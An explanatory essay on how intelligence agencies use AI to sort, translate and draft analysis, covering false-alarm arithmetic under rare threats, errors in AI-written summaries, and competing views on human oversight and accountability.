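# AI as Analyst Support in National Security Intelligence: False Alarms, Adapting Adversaries and Accountability to Oversight Bodies

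## What AI does for intelligence analysts and how its errors are counted

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign states, armed groups, spies and hackers, and their analysts turn it into warnings and assessments for governments. Agencies collect far more intercepted messages, satellite images, reports from human sources and openly published material than their staff can review. They use artificial intelligence (AI) to filter this material, to translate foreign speech and text and, more recently, to write parts of the assessments. Officials who describe these tools usually add that people still make the decisions. The value of that assurance depends on how often the tools are wrong and whether anyone notices.

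### Where AI enters the work

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president until 2021, saw a role for AI at every stage from collecting information to sending out a finished report. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* describes a system in which sensors do a first sort before transmitting anything. Software then ranks what arrives by urgency, picks out trends, writes summaries and shows a person the top items. It can also flag items that meet conditions an analyst has set. The commission wanted agencies to run all available data through such systems before a human analyst reviewed it. An item that the software ranks low may then never reach a person.

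The tools do different jobs. Transcription and translation come early, so their errors carry into any analysis based on the text. A CIA official told Fortune (2024) that the agency already processed huge amounts of foreign-language material this way, including video. Image recognition finds objects or faces in photographs and footage. Anomaly detection compares activity with a record of what is normal and marks departures from it, which are not necessarily threats. According to *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* (Edwards, 2026), the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, uses anomaly detection on space and ground operations to help protect them from cyberthreats. A threat detector looks for resemblance to known threats, as a malware classifier does when it compares a new file with known malicious ones.

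The newest AI tools for intelligence analysts are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Agencies want to use them for summarising, drafting and editing.

### Confirmed use and announced plans

The CIA has made the largest claims. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, describes the 300 projects as tests, in areas such as data processing and translation. Projects under test are not yet tools that analysts depend on, and neither article gives the number that reached daily use.

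The outlets also describe the report differently. Defense One says the agency used AI to generate it, The Decoder calls it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a document produced with no human involvement. None of the three quotes Ellis directly on this point, gives the report's subject, or says whether an officer read it before it went to its audience. "Without human involvement" might describe only the drafting or the whole process up to delivery, which would be a far bigger step.

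Ellis expects the planned "AI co-workers" to be in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against tradecraft standards (the agency's rules for sound analysis) and flag trends. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. That is hard to reconcile with having AI draft key judgments, which are an assessment's main conclusions, because analysts would then start from a drafted conclusion. Within a decade, Ellis foresees officers managing teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, already spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" in the present tense in a June speech, but *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026) lists no analytic tools in use.

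The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, has used AI for longer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that it has done so for decades. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, says the NSA is known to use AI to gather information on foreign governments, process human language, search networks for threats, and monitor its own analysts at work, but that the public knows little else.

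The NSA's newer ambition, to have AI sift very large data sets for its analysts, was still a plan in September 2026. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". A reorganisation that gives AI its own mission centre was due to begin in October and reach full capacity in January 2027 (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). Tim Kosiba wants "access to all the models" on the market but did not identify the ones the NSA relies on now, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

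Canadian agencies have published more detail. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), a signals intelligence and cyber defence agency, uses machine learning to classify malware and detect patterns that point to attacks on federal networks, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). CSE says in its AI strategy that its staff have long developed their own AI tools. For its intelligence work, CSE is "increasingly incorporating" AI to identify foreign threats, according to its annual report (2026). The commentator Wesley Wark highlights the report's mention of "semantic" data analysis, which goes beyond traditional keyword search.

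CFJC Today reported in January 2026 that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates espionage, terrorism and foreign interference, would start testing comparable tools early that year. The tests would cover AI for transcription, translation and document examination, and a chatbot-style tool to write, edit and summarise. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, disclosed in 2024 that it used face-matching to sort large volumes of images and video, but only on lawfully obtained evidence. Canada's foreign ministry has a tool named Document Cracker that searches documents and monitors new ones for chosen topics, people and places. The transport ministry was still developing a system that uses open sources to assess threats to passenger aircraft.

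Most of the confirmed uses are sorting, translation or detection. Drafting tools are mostly still being piloted or have only been promised, with two exceptions at the CIA: the autonomous report, and a language-model tool that the agency's official described to Fortune in 2024 as a "home run". The two kinds of tool make different errors, and detectors are much easier to score.

### From a score to an alert

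A detector takes in measurements of a record, a person or an event and returns one number, the score. The more the case resembles the threats in the training data, the higher the score. The agency chooses a threshold, and any case that scores at or above it raises an alert, which marks the case for an analyst's attention.

Take an invented malware classifier with two inputs. Let *x* be the share of a file that is encrypted and *y* the number of unfamiliar internet addresses that the file contacts. Training has fixed the weights as follows:

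z = 4x + 0.5y − 4

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A file that is 90% encrypted and contacts three addresses has z = 1.1 and a score of 0.75. A file that is half encrypted and contacts two has z = −1 and a score of 0.27. With the threshold at 0.5, only the first file raises an alert.

A chart with *x* on one axis and *y* on the other can plot every possible file as a point. The files that score exactly 0.5 lie on the straight line 4x + 0.5y = 4. This line is the decision boundary, which separates files that raise an alert from files that do not. If the agency raises the threshold to 0.8, the line shifts and the first file no longer raises an alert, although the file itself has not changed. Working detectors may have thousands of inputs, and their boundaries curve in ways that nobody can draw.

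Suppose the classifier examines 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Each file ends up in one of four cells:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Not a threat | 120 false positives | 9,780 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A false positive is an alert on something harmless, and a false negative is a real threat that raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real threats, which in the table is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of real threats that raise an alert, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%.

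Accuracy, the share of all files that the classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure of how well it detects threats. Its accuracy here is 98.6%. A classifier that never raised an alert would miss every threat but still score 99%, because 9,900 of the 10,000 files are harmless.

Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. A stricter setting might catch 60 of the 100 malicious files with 30 false positives, which gives a precision of 67% and a recall of 60%. A looser one might catch 95 but produce 900 false positives, raising recall to 95% and dropping precision below 10%. Precision also falls when real threats become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The right setting depends on how many wasted hours an agency will accept to avoid one miss, which is a policy decision even if an engineer makes it when configuring the classifier.

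Precision is also the easier of the two ratios to observe. Analysts who work through the 200 alerts see each false positive, so they learn roughly what the precision is. Nobody opens the other 9,800 files, so the 20 misses among them stay hidden until one does damage, unless the agency tests the detector on cases with known answers or has people inspect a sample of the files it didn't flag.

Even then, someone has to know the right answer. A laboratory can analyze a suspicious file and determine what it does. A person whom a system marks as a possible foreign agent may never be charged or cleared, so nobody can say for certain which cell of the table the case belongs in. Counts for malware therefore deserve more trust than counts for people. None of the officials quoted above gave a precision or recall figure for any tool.

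### Errors in a written draft

A language model that summarises ten reports produces paragraphs rather than sorting the reports into alerts and non-alerts, and a paragraph can be mostly right but still contain errors.

For example, one of the ten reports might come from an untested source, who heard from a colleague that the director of a shipping firm "may have met" a military purchasing officer in March. A second report, from a newspaper, might mention that the firm has bought two new vessels. A draft summary could go wrong in at least three ways. It could invent a link by stating that the firm bought the vessels for the military, which neither report claims. This error is dangerous because it looks like the kind of connection analysts look for. The summary could also drop a caveat by stating that the director met the officer in March, which turns a second-hand possibility into a fact even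 though every noun in the sentence is correct. Or it could misattribute the source by crediting the meeting to an intercepted call. Analysts weigh a claim by where it came from, and if the same rumour appears once under its real source and once under a false one, two independent sources will seem to agree.

A checker can still count such errors, but it takes more work. The checker breaks the draft into single claims and compares each with the reports. The share of claims that the reports support is somewhat like precision, and the share of the reports' important points that appear in the draft is somewhat like recall. But the checker has to decide what counts as one claim and which points are important, and two competent checkers may disagree. Counting also gives every error equal weight, although a missing "may have" is likely to mislead a minister and a wrong date for the ship purchase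 is not.

An analyst can at least see from the malware classifier's score of 0.75 that the case is close to the threshold. A prose summary has no such score, and an unsupported sentence can read as smoothly as a well-sourced one. To find the error, the analyst has to go back to the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### Who answers for the judgement

Agencies respond by keeping AI in an advisory role, where its output informs a judgement that a named person makes and answers for. Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow". CSIS says that its staff review AI outputs for accuracy and appropriateness. CSE's chief, Caroline Xavier, calls the technologies "fallible" and promises to keep expert humans "in the loop", the Canadian news station CJME reported. At the NSA, Kosiba says that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models'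 output, but the purpose he gives is compliance with the law, which does not ensure that the output is true.

Unlike the definition, none of these statements specifies who answers for an error. The definition is also hard to meet in some cases. A case in which an analyst reads an alert and decides what to do about it clearly qualifies. It is less clear who made the judgement about the 9,800 files that nobody opened, and the CIA's autonomous report qualifies only if an officer took responsibility for its contents before it went out.

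Oversight bodies, which examine intelligence agencies from outside their chain of command, are partly responsible for checking whether an agency keeps to the arrangement. There are several kinds, and their powers differ considerably.

An inspector general audits an agency and investigates complaints about it. The CIA and the NSA each have one, who works close to the agency's staff and files but also reports to Congress.

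Courts review intrusive acts in advance when an agency needs a warrant. CSIS obtained 100 warrants in 2025 (CSIS, 2026). A judge works mainly from the application, so the judge may not learn that an AI alert helped create the suspicion unless the agency includes that in the application.

A commissioner is usually a senior or retired judge with a standing mandate over particular powers. Canada's must be a retired superior court judge and works part-time, according to the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report*. The commissioner approves or refuses certain activities while CSE and CSIS are still planning them.

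Review agencies mostly look at past activities. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which is now studying how the security agencies use AI, has a statutory right to all the information they hold except cabinet confidences. It can ask for access to the AI systems as well as documents about them.

Parliamentary committees question ministers and agency heads, often in private, and report to the legislature or the head of government. In the United States, the intelligence committees also help set budgets and write the law, which gives them leverage that a review agency lacks. Committee members are politicians with many other duties, and they depend heavily on what agencies and their own small staffs tell them.

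## Four views on how far intelligence agencies should rely on AI

Few people in this debate want AI to make final intelligence judgements. They disagree about how much AI should be allowed to do before a person gets involved, and about whether that person can still catch its mistakes.

Britain's signals intelligence agency wants software to sort material for people to judge. The director of the CIA thinks agencies lose more by waiting for safer tools than by adopting imperfect ones. Some American critics, most writing in the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, argue that no statistical system can pick future terrorists out of a population. Other scholars and campaigners doubt that human supervisors and secret oversight control these systems in the way agencies promise. The views overlap, since someone can oppose using AI to search for terrorists but support using it to translate their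 messages.

### Software sorts and people judge

GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and defends networks, gives the fullest official statement of this position in its 2021 paper *Pioneering a New National Security*. Its argument starts from its estimate that the amount of data in the world almost doubles every two years, and no agency can recruit analysts at that rate.

GCHQ calls its approach "augmented intelligence". Software gathers information from relevant sources and flags what seems significant for an analyst to review, but takes no action itself. GCHQ compares this to medical software that checks retina scans. A developer trains the software on scans that a specialist has labelled as healthy or diseased, then tests it on other labelled scans. A doctor still makes the diagnosis but reaches the sickest patients sooner. The comparison suits malware better than suspected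 agents and terrorists, because often nobody can supply the correct label for a suspect.

GCHQ accepts that AI copes badly with ambiguous problems, sparse data and situations where the past is a poor guide to the future. Its specialists share outside experts' worries about using AI to predict what individuals will do. They would let software rank data and suggest behavioural indicators, but they do not trust it to make independent decisions from them. They say AI is "not yet sophisticated enough", so this limit could change as the technology improves. GCHQ also wrote in 2021 that engineers could build systems only for narrowly defined problems, a description that language models have since made out of date.

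It makes an exception for cyber defence. A network under attack may need protection almost instantly, and GCHQ remarks that few analysts would want a firewall to need human confirmation before acting. People can set the system's rules in advance and examine its record afterwards, but they cannot review each action before it happens.

The most detailed defence of AI as a supervised adviser is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented classifier output in a scenario about election security. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, commissioned the work.

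Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI is itself a risk. British standards for intelligence assessment, set by an office the government created after Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons, require analysts to be comprehensive. An analyst who ignores a tool that could search far more material may miss a report that contradicts the draft assessment. Enough such omissions could leave a government with no warning of a threat.

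Hughes and colleagues attach demanding conditions to the use of AI because its outputs are probabilities, its workings are often opaque, and errors can build up when one model feeds another. They want agencies to monitor systems continuously and adjust them regularly. They also propose a formal accreditation programme that would check each model's robustness, security and transparency and record its known biases. The organisation that writes an assessment would remain responsible for evaluating the error rates of the tools behind it, which would require more of an analyst than reading an alert and agreeing with it.

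Some of their own findings show how hard this would be. Checking AI output by hand could use up the time that the AI saved. A good check also requires an analyst who knows the subject better than the model does, which agencies cannot always guarantee. And a tool tuned to familiar data may keep searching that kind of data when the relevant evidence is elsewhere. The officials they studied were more confident that AI could identify events than that it could work out their causes, and they trusted it more when other kinds of sources agreed.

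The study leaves out operational decisions, the use of AI-derived intelligence to justify investigations or warrants, and attacks on the AI systems. In those cases an error may harm a particular person, or an opponent may be trying to cause the error. The findings therefore support using AI to advise on strategic questions, such as a foreign government's intentions, much more strongly than using it to select people for investigation.

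### The cost of waiting

Ratcliffe argued to a technology-industry audience in Washington on 30 June 2026 that if missing a connection is a failure, adopting AI slowly also harms people. He said that the country that best harnesses technology will determine the global future and that America's adversaries are working to steal and manipulate its advances. He likened the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". He argued that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, and said it will "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go".

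Ratcliffe's best evidence is about purchasing. Before he became director, the CIA could take 24 months to buy a technology for use across the agency, and a security assessment took at least nine months more. The whole process often took three years or longer. A language model bought on that schedule would be several generations old when it was first used. Ratcliffe aims to complete most purchases within six months, and he reports nearly 400 purchases in half a year.

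Those figures measure how fast the agency buys tools, not whether they work, and some of the old delay was a security check. Ratcliffe says the CIA is removing red tape and moving authority to the lowest possible level, but he does not specify which tests a new tool must still pass.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, has worked out the reasoning more fully. According to Defense One, it also hosted the April event where Michael Ellis announced the CIA's AI "co-workers". SCSP held workshops in Washington and Canberra with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The resulting report, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), concedes that agencies' worries about the AI of the time were "well-founded at present". The systems had technical limits, and agencies lacked clear legal guidance. Some managers had banned generative AI or restricted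 it to simple jobs such as summarising documents.

SCSP thinks these managers were wrong to plan for AI as one more piece of software, to adopt when it was ready. An agency also needs computing power, secure data storage, trained staff and new standards, and it cannot build all of that as soon as a good model appears. SCSP urges managers to plan around what AI will probably be able to do in three to five years. If they keep planning around current tools, they will always be behind, and adversaries may meanwhile learn to use the new ones.

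The group also questions how good the present system is. Human analysts collect and weigh most evidence by hand, which makes them more likely to miss a report that complicates or contradicts their main argument. A model that can hold far more material at once could bring that report to their attention. This is a fair point, since AI should be compared with how analysts work now rather than with a perfect analyst. SCSP's argument would be stronger with measurements of how the same analysts perform with and without the tool.

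Part of the group's forecast has held up. In September 2024 it expected language models to deliver well-reasoned assessments at scale within three years. Ellis announced the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report 19 months later, though nobody outside the agency can say whether that report was well reasoned.

Supporters of close supervision and supporters of speed disagree most about the review of finished drafts. SCSP wants agencies to keep stringent standards for accuracy, but it also says the review process has a lot of "human redundancy" and that managers could save time there. However, if the first reader accepts a fluent but false sentence, a second or third reader is the last chance to catch it before it reaches a minister.

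Correcting errors in use also works only when somebody notices them. If a malware detector misses an attack, the network will often fail and reveal the error. But if a summary drops a caveat and leads an analyst to give too little weight to a foreign leader's intentions, the analyst may never find out why the judgement was wrong. Ratcliffe's approach is therefore more convincing for tools with quick and visible results than for drafting assessments, and the CIA plans to use AI for both.

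An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the problem lies in the work surrounding the analysis. An analyst may receive machine-generated connections in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sources and for a manager to approve the product. Faster analysis can lengthen that queue. The CIA is expanding its AI tools, but according to the same piece, Ellis said that the agency's analysts were still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite the output.

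### Too few terrorists to learn from

An older argument concerns the use of AI to search a whole population's records for people who may be planning an attack. Officials in the early 2000s called this data mining. The best-known case against it is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006). Jeff Jonas was chief scientist of a data-analysis group at IBM, and Jim Harper directed information policy at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

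Jonas and Harper distinguish two kinds of search. In a subject-based search, an investigator starts with a known person or thing and follows links to others, for example from a suspect to the people who share his address. In a pattern-based search, the investigator has no suspect and looks for a statistical pattern that might reveal one. They want agencies to get better at subject-based searches, but reject pattern-based searches for terrorists.

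Their first reason is that a model has too little to learn from. Banks build fraud detectors from many thousands of known frauds a year, and retailers have millions of customers to study. Major terrorist attacks occurred once or twice every few years, and each differed from the last in its planning and execution. More records about ordinary people would not fill the gap, because the missing examples are of attackers. Flagging anyone whose behaviour looks unusual would not solve the problem either, because most people are unusual in some respect and a terrorist could evade the system by living as normally as possible.

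Their other reason is the harm a false alarm can do. When a shop uses data mining to choose households for a mailing, more than 90% of its targets typically do not respond. Each mistake costs the shop perhaps a dollar and takes a moment of the household's time. A false alarm about terrorism can take up days of investigators' work and expose an innocent person to surveillance. Because terrorists are so rare, even a test that looks very accurate would flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

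Jonas and Harper test their argument on a real case. Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, searched his records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest links to terrorism. Ethnicity and religion were key criteria. An early search returned 32,000 people. Asher eventually listed the 1,200 he considered the biggest threats, including five of the 19 hijackers.

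Jonas and Harper treat the list as a failure. Its precision was 0.4%, and it missed 14 of the hijackers. Asher also had the advantage of searching after the attack, when everyone knew who had carried it out and how.

A supporter of AI as a sorting tool could interpret the same numbers more favorably. About one name in 240 on the list was a hijacker's, compared with roughly one in 16 million in the US population. That concentration would be useful if an agency only had to decide which files to read first, but it would not justify watching 1,200 people. Even the concentration is hard to credit because Asher searched with hindsight, and nobody knows how his search would have performed in August 2001, when it could have saved lives.

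Jonas and Harper argue that the failure before the September 11 attacks was a failure to follow up leads. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it had linked to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. He and another future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, got California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it gave one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, 30 days to find him. Several hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers and payment cards, so finding one could have led investigators to others.

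This argument is persuasive about 2001, though the authors admit that it is easier to make in hindsight. It helps less against an attacker with no links to anyone the authorities already know, because a subject-based search has to start from a known person.

The argument spread quickly. Two days after the paper was published, Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, called it "definitely worth reading" in *CATO Report on Data Mining and Terrorism* (Schneier, 2006). A writer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, who had already argued that data mining could not work, now concluded more bluntly that the public loses privacy to it and gains no security in return, so there is no trade-off between the two (Stanford CIS, 2006). In January 2007 Harper (2007) told a Senate committee that data mining would bring law-abiding Americans under investigation for lawful behaviour.

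A committee of the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, gave the view more official weight in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was neither feasible nor a desirable goal. But it accepted that pattern searches might help investigators decide where to spend limited time, as long as nobody took action against a person because of a search result alone. That leaves some room for the kind of sorting GCHQ later described.

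Taipale (2007), who also testified to the Senate, disagreed with the critics and maintained that counterterrorism needs predictive tools. He proposed designing the systems to protect privacy, including through tamper-proof audit records, so that familiar forms of oversight could still work. Such records would help an inspector find misuse, but they would not supply the missing examples of attackers or make the alerts more precise.

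AI has improved greatly since 2006, which weakens part of the argument. A modern language model can read what people write, whereas the systems Jonas and Harper had in mind mostly compared purchases, journeys and calls. A message about how to build a bomb is more useful to an investigator than a record of a flying lesson. But terrorists are still rare, so the problem of innocent people among the alerts remains. The argument also does not apply to malware, which is common, or to transcription and translation.

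### Doubts about the supervisors

GCHQ, Ratcliffe and SCSP all rely on people to correct AI errors. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, challenged that reliance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Most of his evidence came from fields outside intelligence, such as criminal justice.

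Green's first objection is practical. The policies rely on people to recognize when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, but the research suggests that they mostly cannot. People accept bad advice, a tendency known as automation bias, and also reject good advice.

He then argues that an ineffective supervisor can be worse than none. Officials may approve a doubtful system because a human will be checking it. When something goes wrong, the person at the screen takes the blame instead of the managers who chose the tool and the company that sold it. An analyst who has to clear hundreds of alerts a day could easily end up in that position.

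Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. An intelligence agency could prepare that case in private, but it could hardly submit it for public review without telling its targets how it looks for them.

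Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, examines that difficulty in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy of national security work. Citizens cannot see into it, so they depend on others to oversee it, such as congressional committees, inspectors general, courts and the government's own lawyers. The inner box is the AI system, because even the people who use it may not understand how it gets from data to output.

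Secrecy and the opacity of AI each make the other harder to overcome. An inspector with security clearance can read every document in a file and question the analyst who wrote it, but this is little help if the analyst acted on a score that nobody in the agency can explain. Outside computer scientists who might be able to explain the score usually lack clearance. Deeks wants stronger checks on how agencies use AI, so that their decisions remain lawful and someone has to give reasons for them. She does not conclude that agencies should give it up.

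For *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the British campaign group Privacy International pieced together evidence of intelligence agencies' secret use of AI from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, mainly about the United Kingdom. The group concludes that agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify intelligence targets. It also finds that British governments exempt the intelligence agencies from many rules even when they regulate technology, and that the agencies therefore use AI "with few guardrails or consequences".

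The evidence is necessarily indirect, as the group acknowledges by using words such as "appear" and "likely". It does not show how often agencies use these capabilities or how often the results are wrong. In an earlier submission to a United Nations human rights expert, Privacy International (2025) took a stricter position on counter-terrorism, arguing that some risks of AI "cannot be adequately mitigated". If so, better supervision would not be enough, and governments would have to ban some uses.

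GCHQ gives a very different account of British controls. A minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve an interception warrant. The agency assesses whether any intrusion into privacy is necessary and proportionate, both when it trains AI on operational data and when it applies AI to that data. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, a watchdog with a panel of technology experts, can audit these assessments. These controls are hard to reconcile with the claim of "few guardrails". Many of them, however, concern whether GCHQ may intrude on someone's privacy, and a lawful, proportionate search can still return the wrong name.

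Another critic, writing on about:intel, a European site for debate on intelligence, welcomed GCHQ's openness but called its ethical approach vague and wanted a concrete one that starts from human rights. In a dispute, a tribunal can apply the legal test of whether an intrusion was necessary in a democratic society, but it would struggle to decide whether a system had shown enough "empowerment", one of the values that GCHQ lists.

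Opponents of data mining share these critics' complaint about secrecy. When senators asked whether data mining had prevented any attacks, Harper (2007) replied that secrecy made it difficult to know which programmes used it, let alone whether they worked. Agencies have a real reason for some of that secrecy, since a terrorist who knows what raises an alert can avoid doing it, but it also protects systems that do not work.

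### Where the views meet

Translation is the least disputed use. SCSP lists it among the routine tasks that AI will soon handle on its own. According to Hughes and colleagues, a 2020 GCHQ-funded review by RUSI, a British defence think tank, put machine translation in its first group of priorities. Jonas and Harper's objections do not apply to it. Translation software has plenty of examples to learn from, and a linguist can go back to the recording when a phrase matters.

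Even perfect translation would still raise Privacy International's concern about vast quantities of private data. According to The Cipher Brief, the NSA's language programme identifies speakers, translates more than 90 languages and lets analysts sort through millions of intercepted communications. An agency that once had to choose which conversations to translate can now search nearly all of them.

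Supporters of supervised AI also share much of the doubt about predicting terrorists. RUSI's researchers had access to secret British material and still judged that AI was unlikely to predict threats from individual terrorists or criminals, according to City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats*. But the review also made behavioural analysis of individuals one of its three priorities. Jonas and Harper could accept that for someone investigators already have reason to suspect, but they would object if the analysis supplied the suspicion.

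### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. For example, no experiment can settle how many innocent people an agency should be allowed to investigate to prevent one attack. But each side also relies on claims that evidence could support or undermine.

GCHQ's model of AI sorting and human review works if analysts can get through the alerts and enough of them are real. If nearly all are false alarms, analysts spend their time clearing innocent people, and Jonas and Harper are right about the waste.

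Ratcliffe's plan to correct course while using AI assumes that the CIA can find and repair errors faster than its opponents can exploit them. Hughes and colleagues make a similar assumption about continuous monitoring. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how quickly adversaries learn to avoid an alert and how long an agency takes to notice and retrain its model.

Whether analysts reliably catch bad AI output matters to nearly every view. If they do, Green's criticism is much weaker for intelligence work, where staff are trained to question sources. If they do not, the assurance that people still decide is worth little, and SCSP's suggestion to trim the review process is more dangerous.

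Deeks's argument depends on how opaque AI systems are. Hughes and colleagues point to techniques that show which inputs influenced a result, and they cite researchers who believe that engineers can make all software sufficiently interpretable. An accurate explanation would let an inspector with clearance see how the model reached its result, but a plausible false one would be worse than none because it would give the inspector a reason to stop asking questions.

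Testing could help settle the other disputes, but some tools are easier to test than others. An agency can try a malware detector on thousands of files it already knows to be malicious or harmless. A system that looks for terrorists is harder to test, as well as harder to build, because of the shortage of past attackers that Jonas and Harper describe. With only a handful of real cases, an agency cannot say with any confidence how many terrorists the system would miss.

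## How many alerts are false when real threats are rare

The hypothetical malware classifier had a precision of 40% partly because one file in a hundred was malicious. People who plan attacks or spy for foreign states are far rarer, so an agency searching for them would get mostly false alarms even with a much better detector.

### Working out the precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are real threats, depends on recall, the base rate and the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of real threats that raise an alert, and the base rate is the share of real threats among all the records the system examines. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that raise an alert. People often confuse it with the share of alerts that are false, but when real threats are rare enough, a detector that flags only one harmless record in a thousand can still be wrong in almost every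 alert.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, connects these quantities. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Real threats that raise an alert make up a share *rb* of all cases, and harmless cases that raise an alert make up *f*(1 − *b*). Precision is the real alerts divided by all the alerts:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

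Suppose an agency examines 10 million records, of which 100 concern real threats. Its detector has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the threats and misses 10. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless records. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alerts are real, a precision of 0.9%, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all records correctly.

The same detector looks very different when threats are more common:

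| Real threats in 10 million records | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The number of true alerts falls from row to row, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because nearly all the records are harmless in every case. A precision figure from one population is therefore of little use to an agency in judging another population where threats are rarer.

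Better recall would not help much, because even a detector that caught all 100 threats would have a precision of 1%. To make half its alerts real, the agency would have to cut the false-positive rate to about nine in a million, which is about 110 times lower.

### Why the list can still be useful

An officer who assumed every alert pointed to a terrorist would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Yet one alert in 112 is real, compared with one record in 100,000 before the search, so threats are nearly 900 times more common among the alerts than in the original data. If analysts instead picked 10,090 records at random, they would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any threat.

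This is the argument for triage, which means using alerts to decide what to look at first. The US National Research Council accepted this limited use of pattern searches. An alert with a precision of 0.9% can justify opening a file, but it is a very poor reason to detain someone.

Even just checking the files on the list within a year would take about six analysts if each check takes an hour, and more than 200 if each takes a week. These estimates don't account for the chance that analysts will read less carefully when nearly every file is a false alarm.

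### Adding a second test

Agencies can shorten the list by running the alerts through a second test. Suppose this test also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would pass 81 of the 90 real threats and only about 10 of the 10,000 false alerts. Precision would rise to 89%, but the agency would miss 19 threats instead of 10.

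That result depends almost entirely on the two tests' errors being independent. If the second test also flags a fifth of the false alerts, 2,000 harmless people remain on the list with the 81 real threats, and precision is about 4%.

Tests that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. One test may flag a lorry driver because he crosses a border every week, as a smuggler might, and a second test based on the phone masts he passes will flag him again for the same reason. A report from a human source who knows nothing about the travel records is much more likely to clear him. Even a telephone call to his employer may help more than a second algorithm that uses the same records.

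Agencies can measure this overlap directly by running the second test on alerts that investigators have already shown to be false. They would need to use these alerts because the test's error rate could be much lower in the general population.

### Where to set the threshold

A simple rule shows when a case deserves action. Let *p* be the probability that the case is a real threat. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a harmless case, and *L* the loss from ignoring a real threat that action would have stopped. Ignoring the case costs *pL* on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The agency should therefore act when

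p > C / (C + L)

Suppose missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad as reading a file unnecessarily. Analysts should then read any file with more than about a 0.1% chance of revealing a real threat. Putting someone under surveillance by mistake does more harm and takes more staff, so suppose it is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. The threshold for surveillance is then about 9%. An alert with a 0.9% chance of being real would justify reading the file but not surveillance, so an agency needs different thresholds for different actions.

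The rule applies to the weakest case on the list as well as the average one. Some of the 10,090 alerts will score much higher than others, so the agency may be right to read the highest-scoring half and ignore the rest.

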